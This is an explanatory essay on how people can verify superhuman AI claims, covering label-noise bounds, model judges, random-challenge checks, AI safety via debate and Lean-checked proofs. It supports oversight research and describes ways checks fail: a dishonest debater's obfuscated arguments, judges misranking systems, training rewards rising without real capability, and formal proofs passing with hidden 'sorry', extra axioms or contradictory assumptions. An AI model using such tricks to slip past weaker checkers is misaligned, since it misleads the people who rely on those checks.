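# Verifying claims of superhuman AI performance when the right answer is not quickly known

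## What a claim of better-than-human performance says, and what can check it

A superhuman claim is a claim that an AI system does some task better than a stated group of people, whether typical workers, experts in the field, or the best person alive. For decades the best-known claims were about games, where anyone can see who won. Newer claims are about mathematics, forecasting and scientific research, where a system may give an answer that nobody knew beforehand and somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

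The standard example from games is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. The six games took place under standard tournament time controls, according to *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the machine. Each game ended within hours and the rules of chess determined the result, so nobody had to understand why the machine moved as it did. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out, however, that people can see whether a superhuman chess program wins but cannot determine whether any single move was right.

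Suppose instead that a system produces a proof of a theorem that has been open for sixty years, a probability that a government will fall before next summer, or a finding that a certain gene drives a certain disease. None of these can be checked right away, because few people can read the proof, the forecast has no correct answer until the date passes, and the finding needs new experiments. Systems can also produce more of this work than qualified people can judge. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified at the time. Within days, three had been withdrawn because of a sign error and fourteen more had been revised.

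### The five parts of a claim

A claim of superhuman performance combines five assertions: the result is correct (correctness), it answers the question somebody asked (fit), it is better than what a named group of people achieved (comparison), the system, rather than its helpers or earlier authors, produced it (authorship), and the performance extends beyond the cases shown (generality). Evidence for one of these assertions is often no evidence for the others.

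When most people ask whether a result has been verified, they mean whether it is correct, and correctness has the best-developed checks. But a correct result can still answer the wrong question. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that write machine-checked proofs, stresses that when a proof checker accepts a proof, this shows that a particular formal statement follows from the stated axioms, not that the statement captures the intended problem. The same doubt can arise when a problem is stated in plain English. In January 2026 an AI system solved number 728 in an online collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording was vague at the time, and that the system was given one possible reading, which was not clearly the one Erdős had in mind. The same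 write-up now counts the problem as fully resolved.

A claim of better-than-human performance needs to specify which people the AI is compared with and the conditions under which they worked. Deep Blue played the best player in the world under the same time limits. On a benchmark, the equivalent is a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. A problem listed as open may already have been solved without the list's maintainer knowing, so solving it doesn't by itself show that an AI has done something no person had done. At the end of October 2025, the Erdős website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. Liu notes that another Erdős problem, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team.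 *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to drop an item because its answer was already in the literature. A search found no earlier solution to Erdős problem 728, though no search can rule one out.

Even if a problem is truly unsolved, few people may have tried to solve it. Liu places number 728 among the minor open problems that were solved with known methods. A proof of that sort shows that the system did something no person had done, but not that no person could have done it. It is stronger evidence of the latter when strong mathematicians have spent decades on the problem.

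Anyone judging the authorship of a result has to decide which kinds of help would undermine the claim. After losing the second game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov alleged that a grandmaster had been behind one of the machine's moves. IBM had openly hired grandmasters to advise the team before the match. Few people would object to that, but a grandmaster choosing moves during play would have invalidated the claim. Jiang and colleagues record that two AI systems earned 28 of 42 points at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal, but only after experts had translated the problems into the systems' formal languages. Help may also come from earlier work. Liu reports that when OpenAI published AI solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work. The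 proofs could be correct even if that were true.

Data analysis has a less visible version of the same problem. A system asked which type of cell expresses a certain gene most strongly may work out the answer from the data or recall it from a textbook. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) argues that no evaluation of a single run can tell the two apart, because the difference lies in what the system would have answered if the data had been different. The proposed remedy is to run the system again on data edited to make another cell type the right answer. Only a system that follows the data will then switch to the new answer.

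A striking success is least informative about generality. Deep Blue won by a single point over six games, having lost 4–2 to the same opponent the year before. In mathematics, judging generality requires knowing the number of attempts. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems. According to Liu, Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700. The failures do not make the proofs less valid, and sometimes generality does not matter. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that in science one may care only about solving one particular problem. But the claim that a system is better than mathematicians requires considerable generality, unlike the claim that a theorem is true.

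Other divisions besides this five-part one are possible. Jiang and colleagues sort the evidence for mathematical claims along six dimensions, and they also ask whether outsiders can obtain and rerun the files, what resources the work consumed, and whether the result matters. The last question is useful because a result can pass on all five parts without being of interest to anyone.

### Ground truth and checkers

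*Ground truth* is the correct answer or actual outcome against which people can score a result. For a guess at the number of coins in a jar, it is the actual count. Ground truth may arrive quickly, as with the coins or a game of chess, or slowly. Wei's example of a slow case is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. Sometimes ground truth never arrives. If a court keeps a suspect in jail because a program predicts that the suspect will commit another crime, nobody learns whether the prediction was right, a problem that Fluri and colleagues raise about legal uses of AI. Even when no specialist can supply the right answer, specialists can often say reliably that a given answer is wrong, and *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from this fact.

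A *checker* is any person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects a result, such as the ticket barrier at a railway station. A *trusted check* is a check whose acceptance people are willing to rely on without redoing the work, as shoppers rely on a scale that an inspector has certified. Trust depends on people as well as on the quality of the check. On 21 November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a 17-million-line computer proof of the hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, one day after the proof's release. Mathematicians who trust those communities and their software could then accept the theorem without reading the proof.

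A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong result and *complete* if it never rejects a right one. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The two terms swap meanings when an author thinks of a checker as a finder of faults. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a long-running project on automated theorem proving, calls a verifier complete if it finds every fault and sound if it finds only faults. A verifier that finds every fault never accepts a wrong result, so it is sound in the sense used here.

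A *proxy check* is a cheaper or faster check that stands in for the trusted one. Reading the date on a milk carton is a proxy for testing the milk, and it works as long as the date reliably indicates whether the milk is still good. AI developers rely on proxies during training because they need far more verdicts than experts could give. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that the internal reward, the score a system receives in training, can rise while the evidence for the system's general capability gets no stronger. It adds that public leaderboards rarely test whether the judge used in training agrees with an independent evaluator.

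### Finding an answer and checking it

People can verify some superhuman results because checking an answer often takes much less skill than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 requires some trial and error, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 requires one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can confirm a factorisation in a split second, while finding one is practically impossible. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains that internet security depends on this difference. A completed Sudoku is also easier to check than to solve. The checker confirms that each row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once, which tests correctness. The checker must also confirm that the printed clues are still in place, which tests fit, because a grid with different clues solves a different puzzle.

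These examples can mislead, because people choose them when the check is easy. In the same kind of arithmetic, checking an answer can be harder than producing it. Anyone can produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but a checker who is given only the product has to factorise it to confirm that it has exactly two, which is hard. If the checker is given the primes as well, the check is easy again. The difficulty of checking therefore depends on what comes with the answer. A formal proof is the fullest example of an answer that comes with its own evidence, because it sets out every step in enough detail for a program to test it against fixed logical rules.

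Preparation can also make an answer easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and that a good set of tests spares a programmer from reading the code. But somebody has to write the key first, and it is hard to see who could do that for a task beyond every human expert. For such tasks, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* proposes that people judge only narrow claims, such as whether a particular counterexample is valid. Confirming a flaw that somebody has pointed out is usually much easier than establishing that there are none. However, an answer can survive simply because no critic found its flaw.

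For other tasks, checking saves less work or none. In another of Wei's examples, verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Long research reports pose the same problem on a larger scale. The tasks in *Super Research* (2026), a benchmark for such reports, involve more than 100 retrieval steps and the synthesis of over 1,000 web pages. The paper describes expert review as rigorous but "prohibitively slow, expensive, and difficult to scale". Even a reviewer who checked every citation would have to search the sources again to find what the report wrongly left out, and that search is most of the original work.

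A business strategy is even harder to check. If a system advises a company to leave one market and enter another, the result takes years to appear and also depends on competitors, interest rates and luck. Nobody can rerun those years with the advice the company turned down. Experienced managers can judge whether the plan is coherent and its figures add up, but that is a proxy check, and a poor one for a plan that is supposed to be better than anything they would have thought of.

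Wei argues that AI systems improve fastest on tasks that are easy to check, because developers can train on the results of the checks. If so, the best-supported claims of superhuman performance will mostly be about tasks that are quick to check, and success on those is weak evidence about performance on tasks like the last two.

### Kinds of check

The time needed to check a single result can vary widely. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent proof checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Two days after the announcement, the human-readable guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), was a 265-page working draft with thirteen hypotheses still to prove. Expert readers do not always examine every line. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Plus, a mathematics magazine,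 that referees often aim only to "convince themselves that the methods used are strong enough". The table gives typical times for each check and the parts of a claim it can cover under good conditions.

| Kind of check | What it accepts as evidence | How long it takes | Parts it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest under fixed rules | The final result | Hours to days | Correctness of play as a whole, comparison; generality only over many contests |
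| Proof checker | A formal proof in which every step follows | Seconds to about a day of computing | Correctness; fit only if people also read the formal statement |
| Expert readers | An argument that convinces specialists | Days to years | Correctness, fit; authorship where readers know the earlier work |
| Answer key, tests or grader | A match with the stored answer, a passed test or a good grade | Seconds to minutes, once somebody has built it | Correctness and fit, as far as the key or grader is right; comparison with a human baseline; generality within the kind of task tested |
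| Search for contradictions | Answers that do not conflict with one another | As long as the search goes on | Correctness, but only by exposing errors |
| Later outcome | What actually happened | Days to decades | Correctness; comparison if people answered the same questions; generality over many questions |
| Literature search, work records and repeat runs | No earlier source, a record of who did what, answers that change with the data | Hours to months, with no natural end | Authorship; whether anyone had done it before |

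## What a weaker checker can establish in principle

Statisticians and computer scientists have found several ways for a checker to learn something reliable about a system that outperforms it. The guarantees are mathematically proven, but they depend on assumptions, some of which are hard to test without the right answers.

### Scoring a system against imperfect labels

Most benchmarks score a system against *reference labels*, answers that usually come from people and that the benchmark treats as correct. Suppose that every question has a yes/no answer, that a fraction *e* of the labels are wrong, and that the system's mistakes are independent of the labeller's. The system agrees with a label when both are right. It also agrees when both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer. A system with true accuracy *a* therefore scores

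*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the scores are as follows.

| Who answers | True accuracy | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect system | 100% | 90% |
| A very good system | 95% | 86% |
| A second person as good as the labeller | 90% | 82% |
| A system that copies the labeller's mistakes | 90% | 100% |

The formula does not apply to the copying system, because that system makes the same mistakes as the labeller. A system whose mistakes are independent of the labeller's cannot score above 90% on these labels except by luck, so a score of 97% would be a reason for suspicion.

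Nobody knows *e* in advance, but the benchmark's owner can calculate it from a second person's answers. Two equally good people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of (1 − *e*)² + *e*². If they agree on 82% of the questions, *e* must be 10%. (The equation also allows 90%, which would mean that people do much worse than guessing.) A system that scores 86% then has a true accuracy of (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80, or 95%. This shows that the system is better than the labellers, who are right 90% of the time, even though the owner doesn't know the right answer to any question.

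The inference fails if people make the same mistakes. Suppose one question in ten contains a trap that misleads everybody, and each person also gives the opposite of the answer they meant to give on a random 5% of questions. Each person's true accuracy is 86%, but two people agree on 90.5% of the questions, from which the calculation above estimates an accuracy of 95%. A perfect system agrees with the labels 86% of the time, so its estimated accuracy is 90%, lower than the estimate for the people it outperforms. A system that is misled by every trap but makes no random errors has an estimated accuracy of 100%, although it gets a tenth of the questions wrong.

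*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) replaces this calculation with two bounds that need weaker assumptions. The upper bound is on human accuracy. Two people who are both right always agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one person being right never makes another less likely to be right, the average person's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement rate. With 82% agreement, the bound is 90.6%, close to the true 90%. In the example with traps, it is 95.1%, well above the true 86%. Shared human mistakes make the bound too high, which makes a system harder to certify but does not produce a false certificate.

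Xu and Walder's team take the system's rate of agreement with the combined human label as a lower bound on its true accuracy. This is valid if, on the questions where the human label is wrong, the system gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A system that has learned the labellers' misconceptions violates that condition, and its agreement rate can then overstate its accuracy. If the lower bound is above the upper bound on the average labeller's accuracy and both assumptions hold, the system is better than the average labeller.

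To test the assumptions, Xu and colleagues built two tasks with known answers. Ten online workers looked at 100 images of 20 to 40 objects each and named the most common colour or shape. The average worker was right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes. Both assumptions held. With more than four workers for colours and more than six for shapes, the method correctly showed that the stronger of two trained models was better than people.

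They then applied the method to published results on two language tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the reviews, the best system scored 97.1%, against a strict human ceiling of 96.0%. With 1,821 test sentences, confidence that it was better than the average labeller was 62%. On the sentence pairs, the best system scored 91.9%, against a strict ceiling of 90.4%, and confidence was 99.99% with 10,000 test pairs. On a version of the review task with five grades of sentiment, no system reached the ceiling.

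Those confidence figures account only for chance in the choice of test questions. The systems were trained on labels from the same kind of worker, so they may well have learned the workers' common mistakes, and nobody had true labels to rule this out. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions, but nobody can supply them for a task beyond every expert. The systems were also compared only with the average paid labeller, which is a modest standard.

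### Experts who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* shows how to calculate an accuracy score using specialists' ability to rule out wrong answers. Each question has *K* possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is in their field. A cardiologist, for example, might say that the patient's illness is not a heart disease. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

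A wrong answer from the system will sometimes be the option that the specialist has ruled out. Because the organiser chose the specialist at random, the chance of this is 1 in *K* − 1. If the system avoids the ruled-out option on a share *q* of the questions, its accuracy is therefore

(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 85%.

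A label that only rules out one option carries less information than an ordinary label. To match the precision of one ordinary label, the organiser needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*a* of these labels, where *K* is the number of options and *a* is the system's accuracy. A system that is 80% accurate with four options needs 3.5, but one that is 20% accurate with sixteen options needs 71. In a test on Japanese financial reports from sixteen industries, ruled-out options alone gave an estimated accuracy of 10.8%, with a standard error of about 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4%. On a medical examination with many more labels per option, the estimates were 90.6% and 92.9%, respectively. Combining both kinds of label usually gave steadier estimates than using either alone.

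These experiments simulated the specialists by generating their "no" answers from an existing answer key. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies the effect. If 1% of the rejections wrongly rule out the right answer, a perfect system appears 97% accurate with four options and only 85% accurate with sixteen. The method also needs a list of options that contains the right answer, which an open research problem rarely has.

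### A judge no better than the system it grades

Developers often use a *model judge*, an AI model that grades another model's answers, because it costs far less than an expert. Judges are biased, for example towards long answers or answers like their own. One remedy is to have experts grade a small sample and use their grades to correct the judge's. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much expert labour this can save.

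In their setting every answer is either right or wrong. The judge grades a large number *N* of answers, and both the judge and the experts grade a smaller number *n*. The corrected estimate of the system's score is

average judge grade on the *N* answers + average of (true grade − judge grade) on the *n* answers.

If the judge passes 88% of 10,000 answers, and its pass rate on 200 others is 5 points higher than the experts', the corrected estimate is 83%. This estimate is correct on average whatever the judge's bias, but its precision depends on how strongly the judge's grades correlate with the true ones. If the correlation is weak, the corrected estimate can be noisier than a plain average of the expert grades, so the best version of the method uses a weighted average of the two.

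Even if the judge's grades are free, they can replace only a limited number of expert grades. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make *n* expert grades worth more than *n*/(1 − ρ²) expert grades alone. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true grades at least half the time but no more often than the system is right. In that case, 1,000 expert grades combined with the judge's are worth at most 2,000 expert grades alone. The proof covers right-or-wrong grades on randomly chosen questions, and methods that do not try to model which questions the judge gets wrong.

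To illustrate the limit, suppose that a system is right 95% of the time and its judge grades 90% of the answers correctly. Even if the judge catches every error, it must also wrongly reject 10% of all answers, so two thirds of its objections are false alarms. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the experts', ρ², is then about 0.30, so about 700 expert grades plus the judge give as precise an estimate of the system's accuracy as 1,000 expert grades alone.

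Without correction, a judge can even rank systems in reverse order. Suppose a judge answers yes/no questions with 84% accuracy and marks a system's answer correct when it matches the judge's own. Suppose also that the systems under test are right wherever the judge is right. A system with 90% accuracy then agrees with the judge on 94% of the questions, but a system with 95% accuracy agrees on only 89%, because the extra questions it gets right are ones the judge got wrong. Dorner and colleagues also show that high agreement between judge and experts does little to prevent such errors. If a judge agrees with experts 85% of the time, its scores can be off by 15 points in either direction, and the error can differ from one system to the next.

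In tests on a multiple-choice exam and a chat benchmark, the best possible saving stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. This factor-of-two limit does not apply when judging is easier than doing the task. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the maximum saving rises to a factor of four. Stratified sampling, which divides the questions into groups and samples each separately, rarely saved much more when the systems being tested were leading models.

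Another approach is to use what is known about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that accounts for how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. But whether a correction helps depends on the task. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for a judge's preference for length helped only where length was not a sign of quality. On one set of machine-written summaries, people tended to give the longer ones higher scores, and the correction made it harder to pick out the best.

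### Random challenges

A good average score is weak evidence that any particular answer is right. A checker can test a single claim by questioning the system that made it. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier should accept true claims and reject false ones with high probability.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how random questions can achieve this. An AI system has done a social science study and claims that most of the 300 published papers in the field support one of its statistical assumptions. The check could run as follows.

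1. The system lists 200 papers that it says are correct and support the assumption. It cannot change the list afterwards.
2. The verifier picks one of the 200 at random and reads it.
3. If the paper has a serious error or does not support the assumption, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise the verifier picks again, up to *k* times.

If the claim is false, at most 150 papers support the assumption, so at least 50 of the 200 entries are false. Each pick has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false entry. The probability that a false claim passes *k* independent picks is at most (3/4)^*k*, which is about 5.6% for ten picks and about 1% for sixteen. A list with no false entries always passes. In the terms used earlier, the check is complete, and it is sound except for a small probability that the verifier can lower by making more picks.

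This guarantee requires no assumption about the prover's abilities or motives. A more intelligent prover has no advantage, because it has to fix the list before the verifier reveals which papers it will read. The size of the field doesn't matter either, so sixteen picks would work as well for 3 million papers as for 300.

The check depends on the claimed majority having a margin. Suppose the system lists only 50 supporting papers out of 99. One false entry would then overturn the majority, and each pick has a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. Sixteen picks would miss it 72% of the time, so the verifier may as well read all 50 papers. The verifier must also be able to judge each paper correctly.

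Interactive proofs can do far more than this when the computation has an exact mathematical description. A fast verifier can check any computation that needs a moderate amount of memory, even one that would take far too long to repeat (this is the theorem IP = PSPACE). But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that these techniques do not extend to tasks that involve human judgement. They treat human judgement as an *oracle*, something that answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. Earlier work had shown that no single-prover method can handle every computation that consults an oracle, since the result may depend on every answer being right.

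Chen and colleagues recover a guarantee for tasks whose result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. For these tasks, the verifier needs to consult a person only about 1/ε times, ignoring smaller factors. They suggest that people could often make a task tolerate such errors by rephrasing a question or by taking the majority view of several people.

### What debate needs

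In a long argument, even a single entry on the list may be too hard for the verifier to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way around this. Two AI models argue for opposing answers. One attacks a weak point in the other's case, the other defends it with smaller claims, and they continue until they disagree about something a person can judge. All the possible points and counterpoints form a huge tree, but a debate follows only one path through it.

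*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a computation arranged as a circuit of *s* elementary steps, the judge has to inspect at most log *s* + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The proof assumes that the debaters always find the best move. According to Chen and colleagues, debate between real models needs a proper incentive to debate, equal abilities, and one side that tells the truth. The last requirement rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

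Sometimes refuting a lie is harder, even for an equally able opponent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can quickly test that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her statements is false. To say which, he would have to factorise the number, which is impractical at that size. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and it has also arisen in experiments with human debaters.

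One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that an honest debater with limited computing time can then beat a dishonest one with unlimited time. However, someone has to produce the full argument, which may be enormous.

Prover-estimator debate avoids that by changing Bob's job. He estimates the probability that each statement is true, rather than finding the false one. Alice then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of her ten statements is false and neither side can tell which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever Alice picks, Bob's figure will probably be off by only 10 points, so she will gain little. The method rejects some correct arguments, because an honest Alice can win only if small changes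 in the probabilities of her statements have a small effect on her conclusion. The main theorem originally defined this condition incorrectly, and a July 2026 revision corrected it. Even after the correction, the guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, so it does not certify any particular answer.

Li and colleagues obtain a guarantee for each question. In their protocol, Bob can either show that Alice's argument depends too heavily on a few statements, in which case she loses, or pick a statement at random for further debate, as in the example of the 200 papers. If he has a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false statement at each level, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of following a lie through three levels, so the protocol needs a modest multiple of 64 debates. Checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 statements if each claim rests on 99 smaller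 ones. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better.

All these proofs assume that the judge gets the final, small question right. In experiments, human judges are less reliable. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. About half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Advice from a single model arguing for one answer made no significant difference. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a gain of 6.9 points on claims about COVID-19. Debate helped in both experiments, but accuracy in the first remained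 much closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the near-certainty in the theorems.

The evidence on whether truth has an advantage is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports the idea that lying is harder, at least when a model believes the true answer. But Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts, and on panels made up of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Among single AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

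*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps an AI judge. It uses programming and logic problems with known answers, and compares debate with a one-sided defence of the proposed solution. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pairing, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. The gain therefore came from a second opinion by a better critic,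 and the experiment gives no evidence that repeatedly narrowing a dispute, the process on which the theorems rely, helps the judge.

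## What a proof checker certifies about an AI-written proof

In a debate, a person still has to judge the final, small question, and people often get it wrong. In mathematics, a mechanical check of a formal proof can replace that judgement. Writing such a proof used to take too long for most research. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Nobody is going to read all of it, so readers need to know exactly what a checker establishes when it accepts such a proof.

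### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, and Hales calls it the most popular one among mathematicians. Authors write theorems and proofs in it much as programmers write code. A complete theorem can fit on one line:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The theorem's name is `swap`, and `(a b : Nat)` introduces two natural numbers. The formal statement, `a + b = b + a`, comes before the `:=`, and the proof comes after it. This proof is just a reference to a theorem in Lean's own library. Larger projects build on Mathlib, which by Hales's count has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

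For most proofs, the author instead writes instructions, for example to simplify an expression or to argue by induction, and Lean turns them into a fully detailed proof. The software that does this is large and complicated, but nobody has to trust it, because the kernel then checks every step of the detailed proof. If the software has made a mistake, the kernel should reject the result.

The kernel cannot test *axioms*, the statements that a proof assumes. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if they imply each other. `Classical.choice` allows picking an element from any collection that is not empty. `Quot.sound` allows grouping objects so that equivalent ones count as equal. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner, which shows that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and a version of the logic behind Lean can each be encoded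 in the other if set theory gets some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. But authors can also add their own axioms, including the theorem they set out to prove.

In Lean, someone who has not yet proved a theorem can write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean issues a warning but treats the theorem as proved, so work on the rest can continue. Some projects need only the statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), for instance, uses `sorry` in place of the main theorems' proofs.

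*Compiling* a project means running Lean over all its files. Compilation fails if any file contains an error, but a `sorry` does not count as an error. After compiling, Lean can export the project to a file that contains the definitions, statements and fully detailed proofs, but not the instructions that produced the proofs. Other programs can read that file and recheck the proofs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) strongly recommends using several such checkers, in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the others.

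### Four questions about a checked proof

Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) lists four questions to ask before accepting a theorem as correct because Lean has checked it. They matter most when an AI system wrote the code.

| Question | Failure it catches | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | A valid proof of the wrong theorem | A person who knows both Lean and the subject |
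| Does the code compile? | Errors, missing files, code written for another version of Lean | Anyone with a powerful enough computer |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A hidden `sorry`, an added axiom, a statement that changed along the way | Lean's list of the axioms used; a comparator |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel? | A "proof" of something false | Other kernels, written independently |

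Buzzard's example of a misstated theorem is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that, for any natural numbers `a`, `b`, `c` and `n`, `n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`, meaning that if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles because the two lines only define the statement and do not prove it. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 fixes the error.

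Anyone who tries to prove a false statement will probably notice the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. Suppose the Fermat statement included the extra assumption that *a* is less than 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem would be trivially true and its proof would take one line. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's chat archive, describes a version of this that is easier to miss, in which the contradictory assumptions are attached to variables introduced before the theorem, so a reader who looked only at the theorem would not see them.

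A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the error in the Fermat example by reading two lines. Some major results are nearly as easy to audit. One of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so there is little room for a trick.

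Other statements depend on thousands of lines of new definitions. The Hodge conjecture concerns the shapes that polynomial equations define, and Mathlib does not yet have all the concepts needed to state it. One formal version relies on over 10,000 additional lines. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines are crucial because they define the groups on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the ones that fit no general pattern.

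Still, 5,600 lines are only about 2% of what the file imports. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a similar observation by Kallel and El Louadi that, in another release of AI-written results, the statements people had to audit were a small fraction of the proof. A formal proof still needs expert readers, but it can greatly reduce how much they have to read.

Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on a list. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. But a proof doesn't rule out a list that is too long, because the theorem would still be true, only weaker than intended. And when a formal statement has no proof, as with a conjecture, this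 kind of evidence is unavailable.

Wrong assumptions appear even in careful work. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, spent eight days translating almost an entire paper into Lean. On the second day, the work exposed gaps in the original argument that several independent AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But a comparison with the manuscript on 9 August showed that two branches of the main theorem still depended on assumptions that did not follow from the paper's, so the first formal version did not prove the paper's theorem. Removing those assumptions took further work.

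### From compiled code to a trusted proof

Buzzard declined to make any claim about Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until he had compiled it, which required a much larger machine than his own. He also planned to run it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete a user's files.

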